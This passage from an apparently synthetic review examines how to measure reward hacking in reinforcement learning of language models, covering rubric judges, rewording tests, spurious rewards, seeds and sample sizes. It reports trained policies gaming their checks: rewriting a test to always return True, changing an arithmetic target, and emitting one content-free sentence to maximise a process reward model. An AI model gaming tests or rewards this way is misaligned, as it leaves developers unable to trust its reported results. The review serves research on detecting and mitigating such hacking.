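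Another check, the *self-internalization gap*, needs no outside judge. The policy first receives the rubric along with the question and writes ten answers. The evaluator then computes how probable the same policy finds each of those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [ℓ(answer | question) − ℓ(answer | question and rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric the kind of answer it writes with it. The answers written with the rubric were a good target in these runs. In medicine, the panel gave the starting model 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it, and the score with the rubric did not fall during training.

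The gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 in the four runs, but any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly. The position of the peaks is better evidence, because the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run, while the training reward peaked at or next to the last checkpoint. Stopping at the best checkpoint made little difference, however. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the best panel reward, and choosing it by the gap lost at most 0.13%. The gap also cannot reveal a fault in the rubric, since it measures only how well the policy has learned that rubric.

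### How far to trust the panel

The panel is a stronger reference than the training judge, but it is not ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with experts on about 3,200 criteria each in medicine and science. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies the criteria an answer meets and those it fails, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

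GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it did as well as the panel when measured against the experts' labels. When the panel rejects something this judge credited, there is little reason to assume the panel is right. The 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore include many that an expert would have allowed. The paper calls its exploitation rates lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections, but Kohli's results show that even a unanimous panel can be wrong. Members of this panel matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, far more closely than they matched the experts, which suggests that they share many errors. Another limitation is that the experts labelled answers from older GPT-4 models rather than from the trained policies.

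The difference between the weak and strong judges is better supported, because the panel, the experts and HealthBench all agree on its direction. It is less clear whether the difference generalises to other pairs of judges. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) screened 52 possible judges for rubric rewards and selected 12 for training Qwen3 models, although some runs did not finish. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then graded all the resulting policies on medical, legal and financial tasks. Each training judge's agreement with these same three models was measured as an F1 score.

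LFM2 24B, a judge that agreed very little with the reference judges, produced weak policies, and the smallest ended up well below its starting point. Among judges with higher agreement, agreement predicted policy quality poorly. GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference judges more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy it trained scored 0.37 on HealthBench tasks, against 0.46 for Grok's. On the hard HealthBench tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. Gemma trained one of the best 8-billion-parameter policies, but when Qwen3 8B judged a policy that started from Qwen3 8B itself, the policy ended up worse than before training.

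Gemma 4 26B cost an estimated $0.45 per 1,000 graded tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, so it makes sense to reserve Claude for evaluation, which needs far fewer verdicts than training. Plesner and colleagues had two experts review 50 of Claude's verdicts, and neither found an error. With only 50 cases, the true error rate could still be about 6%, and reviewers who see a verdict may be more likely to agree with it than reviewers who label the answer blind.

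### An accurate judge with a bad rubric

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something that matters. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the same panel of three models and the same answers but removed the rubric. The models compared an answer from the starting model with one from the trained policy, in both orders, and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance, safety and overall quality.

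For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Both comparisons had a clear winner on 432 of the 500 prompts, and on 304 of these the panel favoured the trained policy with the rubric and the starting model without it.

| Rating without a rubric | Starting model | Trained policy |
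|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, since the experimenters did not train a policy on a rubric with more penalties.

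The judges without a rubric also had slanted instructions, which asked them to count false claims and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Some of the preference for the starting model may come from that wording. The preference was milder on HealthBench questions, where the panel favoured the starting model on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner and the trained policy's overall rating was only 0.24 lower.

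Together, the two comparisons separate the possible causes of a misleading reward. If the training judge and the panel disagree about the same answers under the same rubric, at least one of them has applied it wrongly, and the evaluator has a case of *verifier error* to investigate. If the panel prefers one policy with the rubric and another without it, the likely fault is *misspecification*, meaning that the rubric describes the wrong goal. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking as a single gap between the training reward and a quality score that is independent of both the training judge and the rubric. Either fault would widen that gap, so its size does not show which one is present. Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge fixes only verifier error, so the right remedy depends on the fault. In this experiment, the strong judge reduced the loss of overall quality but did not eliminate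 it. The loss roughly halved in medicine and fell from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science.

Tasks with a final answer have the same two faults. The verifier can reject a correct answer, such as 12/36 when the key is 1/3, and the key can be wrong, in which case even a flawless verifier will reward wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are wrong and that 62% of the examples in one sample of database-query tasks had annotation errors. A reference grader that uses the same key as the training verifier will reproduce the key's errors, so it needs a key from another source or one that somebody has checked.

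### One judge and two sets of criteria

If the judge and the criteria both changed, it would be unclear which caused a difference in scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) therefore uses one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to grade the same HealthBench answers against two lists of criteria. The first list is specific to each question and resembles the training rubric. The second reflects a consensus among physicians and was kept out of training. It includes, for instance, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

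Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on the first list from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the second from 54.1 to 26.0. The direction was the same in all three random seeds and in an 8-billion-parameter model. In one case, the user wrote only that their baby had a fever. The trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in a long text.

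Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed this kind of reversal to missing criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of it to how the reward combines the criteria. With a weighted sum, a policy can make up for a missed diagnosis by earning several easy points. The experimenters demonstrated this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and a harmless paraphrase raised it by about the same amount.

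They then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. A policy trained on this reward recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' list. Shortening the original policy's answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. A version that also rewrote each group and added conditions that cancel its credit brought the score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The way the criteria are added up therefore explains part of the reversal, but not most of it, and missing criteria may well explain some of the rest.

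The same work gives reason for caution about judges without a rubric, because two of them disagreed about the science policy. In medicine, both usually preferred the untrained model to the trained one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. An evaluator who had used only one judge would have been confident about the science policy, and these figures don't show which judge was right.

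### Rewording the answers

An evaluator can also keep the policy and the grader fixed and change only the wording of the solutions. This works for graders that score the reasoning, such as process reward models. If the reward reflects sound reasoning, it should stay about the same when a solution is reworded without changing the mathematics. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, using the score from a process reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, as the only reward. They then scored the policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems before and after rewording.

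| Solutions | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording the responses removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The 43% figure in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from this result. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the lost 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content.

Reward that survives rewording depends on a response's content, but that content can still be wrong. On the training problems, the reward climbed above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. Most of the reward that survived rewording must therefore have come from something other than right answers, such as elaborate but faulty reasoning that the reward model scores the same when reworded. The test can show that some of a reward depends on style, but an evaluator still needs a reference grader to find out whether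 the rest came from correct answers.

The 43% also lacks a control, because the experimenters did not report a score for reworded solutions from the starting model. If rewording lowers every score a little, some of the drop is unrelated to training. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rewording lowered a larger Skywork model's scores by 0.02 on average. With the same drop for the starting model's solutions here, the gain after rewording would be 0.472 − 0.226 = 0.246, and the share of the original gain that vanished would be 38%. The correction is small, but the starting model's solutions should be reworded in the same way as the trained policy's.

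The choice of rewrite matters too. *EST-PRM* (2026) altered 4,687 chains of reasoning in several ways that should not affect a grade and scored them with five process reward models. Two of the models, including one from the Skywork family, were most sensitive to position, and two others to padding with extra steps. The model with the highest accuracy on unaltered solutions could be less robust than the others. A test that only rephrases sentences would miss reward that a policy gains by adding steps.

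The rewording test may miss some hacks. When Tiwari and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward, the policy learnt to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward for a solution was the score of its worst step, so a single sentence with no mathematics in it was the safest answer. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. A paraphrase of that sentence would also contain no mathematics and might well get the same reward, and the test would then classify the whole gain as content.

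## Control runs, checkpoints, test problems and sample size

A treated policy can score higher for reasons unrelated to the mitigation, even with a flawless reference grader. The starting model may have had a bad prompt, the mitigation may only have made training gentler, or the treated run may have been lucky. Control runs address the first two explanations. Ruling out luck requires enough test problems and more than one training run per arm.

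### The runs to compare

All accuracies in this table are invented. The same reference grader marks every policy on the same problems.

| Model or run | Accuracy | What a comparison with the treated policy rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, default prompt | 40% | Very little |
| Starting model, fair prompt | 52% | A gain that a better prompt would give without training |
| Random reward | 50% | A gain that the training algorithm gives whatever the reward |
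| Format-only reward | 53% | A gain from tidier answers |
| Untreated | 55% | A gain that the flawed verifier gives anyway |
| Untreated, stopped at the treated policy's KL divergence | 58% | A gain from changing the policy less |
| Treated | 59% | |
| Rewarded by the reference grader | 66% | (a ceiling, not a rival explanation) |

The policy trained with the mitigation is 19 points better than the starting model with its default prompt, but a better prompt alone accounts for 12 of those points. Training with the flawed verifier adds 3, and stopping that run earlier adds another 3, which leaves 1 point for the mitigation.

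A fair test of the starting model uses a prompt that states the answer format clearly, suitable sampling settings, and the same token limit as the trained policies. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting-model scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with scores for the same models from their developers or from standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had understated the starting model's performance, and in quite a few cases the trained model was worse than the starting model under a proper evaluation. Some of the developers' scores came from prompts with worked examples, so the comparison is a little unfair to the papers.

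The early-stopped run matters most for mitigations that restrain optimisation, such as a heavier KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not increase gold reward at a given KL divergence, so stopping sooner would have worked equally well. This control needs no extra training if the evaluator saves the untreated run's checkpoints and picks the one whose KL divergence from the starting model matches the treated policy's.

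The run rewarded by the reference grader shows how much a perfect repair of the reward could achieve. Here the mitigation recovers (59 − 55)/(66 − 55), or 36%, of the accuracy lost to the flawed verifier. Only this run trains on the reference grader, and its policy may learn the grader's faults, so the run should be checked with a second grader or a human-labelled sample.

### Spurious Rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* why runs with random or format-only rewards are worth including. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

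| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | It matches the answer key | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | It matches the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | It matches a wrong answer that won such a vote | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip says so | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

The coin-flip reward carries no information about correctness, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewards based on true answers. Other probabilities of reward, from 0.001 to 0.7, also led to gains of 15 to 20 points. A probability of zero changed nothing, as expected, because every advantage is then zero.

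Models from two other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, mostly stayed about the same or got worse with the random, format and incorrect-label rewards. The OLMo models improved substantially only when the reward used true answers. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved with every reward except the random one.

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already more accurate when it wrote code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, which it could not run. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with each of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. Making the original model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

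The same opening lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%. Egashira and colleagues' policies collapsed when a verifier rewarded the word "python", but Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when Shao and colleagues rewarded it. The difference is consistent with conditional advantage, since code was associated with correct answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and with wrong answers in the others.

Code does not explain all of the gains. When a response had to be in the right format and free of Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared. But with incorrect labels, the gain on MATH-500 remained under the same ban on Python.

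### Why would noise help?

In the revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which usually sets limits 20% above and below a token's previous probability. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so without clipping they should have no effect on average. Once the probability passes the upper limit, clipping blocks further upward pushes but not downward ones, and it does the reverse below the lower limit.

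For a token with a probability of 0.5, the clipping limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping restricts increases and decreases about equally. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above any possible probability, so clipping can stop its probability from falling but not from rising. As a result, the model drifts towards tokens that were already likely.

To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and none of the resulting runs gained reliably over 650 steps. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite when they repeated runs of the same model. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens and that its correction was at least 17 times smaller than the raw training signal. This calculation is less decisive than it looks, because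 the raw signal under random rewards averages out over many updates and a small bias does not. The repeated runs are better evidence against clipping as the explanation for the gains, although Shao and colleagues had also seen unclipped runs succeed or fail by chance.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accept that clipping favours likely tokens but argue that in this case the likely tokens were memorised answers. To detect *contamination*, the presence of test problems in a model's training data, they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. Llama3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, released after the Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none of the problems and answered 2.0% correctly.

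They then generated arithmetic problems that cannot have been in any training data. On these problems, true rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. Shao and colleagues' own results show a similar pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which came out after the model, the rewards other than true answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This is only weak support because each set has just 30 problems.

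*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers and also concludes that random rewards trigger memorisation. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

The model also solves the generated arithmetic less easily than MATH-500. Chen and colleagues argue that this difference in difficulty is what matters, and that strong models gain from random rewards when the problems are easy for them. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained more than the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. But they also state that the models behind the distilled Llama show contamination on MATH-500, so this comparison doesn't show whether contamination or difficulty explains the gains. Shao and colleagues did see the 1.5B model improve, though only after 100 steps.

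Chen and colleagues' mathematical argument also can explain why training a strong model with random rewards is more stable, but not why the model improves. They compute how much of the advantage that correct answers should receive is lost when rewards are random. With n_c correct answers in a group of G, the expected loss is n_c(G − n_c)/G, which falls as a model becomes stronger once more than half of its answers are correct. But this loss equals the full advantage that true rewards would have given, so the remaining advantage is zero on average for any model.

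Much of the gain may simply reflect a better response to the prompt rather than recovered ability. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse with its official chat template than without it, and that its accuracy after training largely converged to the score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post from Shao and colleagues' project, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the reported gains to evaluation artefacts and training heuristics and found that random rewards can make reasoning worse.

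The dispute is unresolved, and the explanations can overlap. Under any of them, a 20-point gain over the starting model is no evidence that the reward contains information, at least on this model and benchmark. Comparing against the untreated run is still valid, but any difference is likely to be small, because training with a coin-flip reward scores only 7.7 points below training with a perfect verifier. The Qwen model that tolerated flipped rewards on 40% of questions in Lv and colleagues' experiments was also tested on MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues found signs that it had memorised some of that set too. An evaluator should repeat the main comparison on a second model family and on problems that neither model can have seen.

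### Clean problems and equal budgets

Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call for *parity-controlled* evaluation, in which the compared models get the same number of attempts, prompts, sampling settings, grader and test set version. They also repeated the truncation audit, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 80% of each problem, answered 58.0% of MATH-500 and 52.5% of an older competition set, but none of AIME 2025. The Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama at completing the text of a set of factual questions, so a general ability to complete text doesn't explain the maths result.

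Contamination can bias the comparison even when both arms start from the same model. If the mitigation changes the style of the answers, one policy may recall memorised solutions more readily than the other. New competition problems and generated problems avoid this, but new competition problems are scarce, and generated ones may be too simple to represent the real task.

Giving one policy more attempts per problem can create an apparent gain even without contamination. Suppose a policy has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 30%, and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If training changed nothing, a paper that gave the trained policy five attempts and the starting model one would still report a 53-point improvement. Comparing both policies at every n avoids this error and also shows whether training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@n, which can happen if it makes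 the answers less varied.

The token limit is also part of the budget. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a stricter limit of 3,072 tokens lowered the starting model's score on AMC, a set of competition problems, from 66.0 to 57.3 and a trained model's from 76.5 to 69.2. The methods ranked in the same order under both limits, but the order might change if a mitigation made answers much longer or shorter.

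When Tu and colleagues re-evaluated published models under one standard set-up, some scores fell sharply. Open-RS3-1.5B dropped from 46.7% to 30.9% on AIME 2024, and STILL-3-1.5B from 39.3% to 31.5%. But six of the 14 published scores they list were lower than the standardised ones, one of them by 6.4 points. The table is therefore better evidence that scores depend heavily on the set-up than that published scores are consistently exaggerated. It also compares scores rather than gains over a starting model.

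Their explanation for STILL-3's drop, that the original paper averaged over 64 attempts, is doubtful. Averaging makes the pass@1 estimate more precise but doesn't raise its expected value, so the gap must come from something else, such as the prompt, the sampling settings or the handling of long answers.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A training run produces many policies, one at each saved checkpoint, and the choice among them can reverse the verdict. These figures are invented:

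| Step | Untreated: reward | Validation | Test | Treated: reward | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 54% | 55% | 0.55 | 52% | 53% |
| 200 | 0.70 | 58% | 57% | 0.60 | 55% | 55% |
| 300 | 0.80 | 55% | 56% | 0.63 | 57% | 56% |
| 400 | 0.90 | 48% | 47% | 0.65 | 56% | 58% |

Choosing checkpoints by training reward selects step 400 in both runs, and the mitigation appears to gain 11 points (58% against 47%). When checkpoints are chosen by test accuracy, the gain is 1 point (58% against 57%). Choosing them on a separate validation set, also marked by the reference grader, selects step 300 for the treated run and step 200 for the untreated one, and the treated policy is then 1 point worse.

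The first and third results are relevant to different practical questions. A developer who has only the training reward would end up with the policy at step 400, so the mitigation would save them from a bad outcome. A developer with a trustworthy validation set could stop the untreated run at step 200, so a mitigation that prevents late collapse is worth much less to them. An evaluator should say which situation the comparison represents.

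Choosing the checkpoint by test accuracy doesn't answer either question properly, because it favours checkpoints whose scores are too high by chance. If ten checkpoints had the same true accuracy and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 3 points too high on average. The bias cancels between arms only if both have the same number of checkpoints and equally noisy scores. With 20 checkpoints in one arm and 5 in the other, the first arm's accuracy would be overstated by about 1.4 points more than the second's. Checkpoints from one run are tested on the same problems and behave similarly, so the real bias is usually smaller.

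*DyJR* (2026) discloses that it had no separate validation set and chose checkpoints on the six test benchmarks. It notes that the last checkpoint, step 240, was best in every run of the comparison, so always using the last checkpoint would have given the same results. The choice of checkpoint matters much more when training collapses. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs without clipping, the distilled Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps and then fell sharply around step 150. Reporting only the best checkpoint would show an 11-point gain and leave out the collapse.

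The length of training also needs to be set in advance, because hacking can start late. On a logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi mention, the training reward and the true reward didn't diverge until about step 250.

### How many test problems

If a policy with 50% accuracy makes one attempt at each of 30 problems, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091

or about 9 points. A 95% interval then runs from roughly 32% to 68%. AIME has 30 problems a year, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15% across 20 evaluations of the same model with different random seeds.

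Repeated attempts remove only some of this error. Suppose a policy solves half of the possible problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. On a test of 30 problems, chance in the attempts contributes about 5.5 points of standard error with one attempt per problem, but only about 1 point with 32. The 1-point figure is close to the standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points that *Consensus as Privileged Context* measured over three evaluations on AIME 2024. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) found a spread of about 2 to 6 points with 8 attempts per problem.

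But the 30 problems are themselves a sample, and another 30 might be harder. Including that uncertainty, the standard error in the example only falls from 9.1 to 7.4 points, however steady the repeated scores look. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports that scores from three evaluations of one model had a standard deviation below 0.5 points on every task measured. It cautions that all three used the same items, and that the choice of items is the main source of error.

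Having both policies answer the same problems helps, because a hard set lowers both scores. What counts is the number of problems on which they disagree. Suppose that on 500 shared problems the treated policy solves 45 that the untreated one misses and misses 30 that the untreated one solves. The gain is (45 − 30)/500, or 3.0 points, with a standard error of

√[(45 + 30) − (45 − 30)²/500] / 500 = 0.0173

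The 95% interval is 3.0 ± 3.4 points, or about −0.4 to 6.4. Two separate sets of 500 problems would give an interval of roughly ±6 points. If there are several attempts per problem, the evaluator averages them before taking the difference for each problem.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the mitigation has no effect. Here it also includes a gain of 6 points, which most developers would want. If the same rates held on 2,000 problems, the interval would shrink to between 1.3 and 4.7 points, and the treated policy would clearly be better.

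### How many training runs

This interval still applies only to the two policies compared. The order of the problems and the answers sampled during training are random, so repeating the same recipe with another seed gives a different policy. To separate the mitigation's effect from this variation between runs, the evaluator has to train several policies in each arm with different seeds.

In this invented example, each arm has three seeds. The untreated runs end at 52%, 55% and 49%, and the treated runs at 56%, 53% and 59%. The means are 52% and 56%, and both standard deviations are 3 points. The standard error of the difference is

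√(3²/3 + 3²/3) = 2.45 points

With only six runs, the evaluator has very little data for estimating the spread, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96. The gain is 4 points, with an interval from about −2.8 to 10.8. Tu and colleagues recommend at least three seeds with 95% intervals. Three seeds are enough to reveal a large spread but often too few to establish a gain of ordinary size.

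More test problems cannot make up for too few seeds. If final accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between one treated and one untreated run has a standard error of at least √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. With a million test problems, each policy's accuracy would be known almost exactly, but the standard error would still be about 4.2 points. Adding seeds on the same small test set does not reduce the error from the choice of problems.

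*Why2Speak* (2026) shows the danger of relying on one seed. It compares two reward objectives, with three seeds each, by how much a model's actions depend on its stated reasoning. For the accuracy objective, the effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, so an experimenter with one seed could have reported a significant positive or negative effect.

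A paper's main result can also reverse with a different seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tests a variant of GRPO that gives more credit to rare correct solutions. In the main experiment, which used seed 42, the variant beat GRPO on AIME by 8.6% to 7.6% at pass@1, but it lost narrowly with the other two seeds. At pass@256 it led with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, so that advantage is much more credible.

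The spread between runs depends on the model, the task and the method. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the spread was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-problem test. *Consensus as Privileged Context* reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs. Three runs can also agree by chance. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), which covers classical reinforcement learning rather than language models, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3.

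Once the evaluator has an estimate of the spread σ, the usual formula gives the number of seeds per arm needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level:

seeds per arm ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

With σ = 3 and δ = 4, this is about 9. With σ = 5, it is 16 for a 5-point gain and 98 for a 2-point gain, in line with the figures in *What Broke & Why* (2026). That source stresses that σ must be the spread between independent training runs. Using the variation between prompts, or between neighbouring steps of one run, gives a meaningless answer.

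When some runs collapse and others don't, the evaluator should report the outcome of every seed, because averages and standard deviations summarize such results poorly. Gupta and Joshi describe training against a judge in which 5 of 10 seeds collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. If half of all untreated runs collapse, there is a one in eight chance that none of three untreated seeds will, and the experiment will then show no collapse for the mitigation to prevent. Even 5 collapses in 10 untreated runs compared with 1 in 10 treated runs is not conclusive, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.14.

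## What experiments found when they measured both

To learn whether less hacking brings more correct answers, an experimenter has to measure both for the same policies. Two experiments did this on coding tasks with a deliberate loophole, and a third did it on medical questions, with less clear results. Each covers only one family of hacks, which is typical. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that most mitigations have been tried against only one kind of error.

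### Countdown-Code

One problem in Countdown-Code, the two-file arithmetic task, gives the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57. A correct answer is 83 − 96/6 − 10. Khalifa and colleagues print two failed attempts at this problem. One policy rewrote the test so that it always returned True. The other changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Both tricks earn the full training reward without solving the problem.

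The experimenters tried their mitigations on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model in their study. They first fine-tuned it on 15,599 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 187 (1.2%) of which were hacks. Then they trained it with GRPO on new problems, with eight answers per problem. The reward combined the test result with a format reward.

Without a mitigation, the policy almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning but learnt to do so within 100 steps. In the final evaluation, it hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely next token and 85.0% of the time when it sampled more freely. Its true reward, the share of problems it really solved, fell as it hacked more often.

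Every mitigation brought hacking below 20%, but the true reward ended anywhere between zero and 0.78:

- A strict prompt, which forbade any trick and warned that tricks would invalidate the solution, drove the true reward to zero.
- A milder prompt, which told the policy to leave the test file alone and concentrate on the arithmetic, left the true reward near 0.40.
- Inoculation prompting lowered the true reward early on, after which it partly recovered.
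- With penalties for hacks, the true reward recovered and kept improving throughout training.
- Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of all.

### Why the same fall in hacking had different results

The effect of the penalties follows from the advantage formula. Take an invented group of eight answers, of which three are correct, two are hacks and three are plain failures. Leaving out the format reward, the advantages are:

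| Reward for a hack | Correct answer | Hack | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no penalty) | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 0.75 | +0.98 | +0.42 | −1.26 |
| 0.50 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
| 0.25 | +1.26 | −0.42 | −0.98 |

Without a penalty, GRPO reinforces hacks as strongly as correct answers. With a small penalty, it still reinforces hacks, but less than correct answers, and with the largest penalty it discourages them. This agrees with the experiment, where larger penalties suppressed hacking better. But as explained earlier, these penalties change nothing in a group without a correct answer, so any remaining hacks should be concentrated on problems the policy cannot solve. Khalifa and colleagues do not break down the remaining hacks by whether the policy can solve the problem, so this prediction is untested.

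Filtering the data leaves the reward unchanged, so a hack would still earn 1, but the policy produces hacks so rarely that GRPO doesn't reinforce them. Almost all the answers that pass the test are then correct. The same model also did not discover the hack when the experimenters skipped the fine-tuning.

Inoculation prompting has the opposite effect during training. With the loophole described in the prompt, the policy hacked on nearly 100% of its training answers. When all eight answers in a group earn a reward of 1 by hacking, every advantage is zero and the policy learns no arithmetic from that problem. Removing the description at test time almost eliminated the hacking but did not make up for the missed practice. This explains the early loss of true reward but not the partial recovery.

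The results for the two prompts that forbade hacking are harder to explain. Neither prompt changed the reward, so a hack still earned 1 and the strict prompt's warning was false. Under the strict prompt, the policy ended with no correct answers and fewer than 20% hacks, so more than 80% of its outputs must have failed the test. Khalifa and colleagues do not establish the cause. Successes may have become so rare that the outputs in most groups differed only in their format reward, which then drove the updates. Testing the trained policy with the ordinary prompt would show whether it had lost the ability to solve the problems or only responded badly to the instruction.

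### What each method needs to know

Filtering requires an *oracle*, an exact check of correctness, but only once and on a fixed set of solutions, while the penalty has to identify hacks during training. Khalifa and colleagues argue that this doesn't take an oracle in Countdown-Code, because a wrong answer can pass only if the policy has edited a file, and a simple comparison with the original files reveals any edit. But the two checks can disagree. If a policy writes a correct expression and also tampers with the test, the penalty formula in the paper gives the answer the full reward, whereas a file comparison would penalise it.

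Rewarding the policy for true correctness would require checking every training answer with the oracle. This is the penalty scheme with p = 1, where a hack gets no reward. Prompting doesn't require an oracle, but the developer has to know about the loophole to forbid or describe it.

Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where a one-time check is feasible, and the penalty otherwise. It is uncertain how thorough the filter has to be. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 solutions, varying only the share of hacks. With 5% hacks, the three policies ended up hacking at rates of about 0.19, 0.40 and 0.80. A filter that missed a tenth of the 187 hacks in the main experiment would leave a share of about 0.12%, far below any they tested.

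The comparison also has no run trained on the true reward, so it isn't clear how close 0.78 is to the best achievable result. The paper doesn't report how much the mitigations' results vary across random seeds. Large differences, such as 0 against 0.78, are unlikely to be due to chance, but the ranking of filtering above the penalties is less certain.

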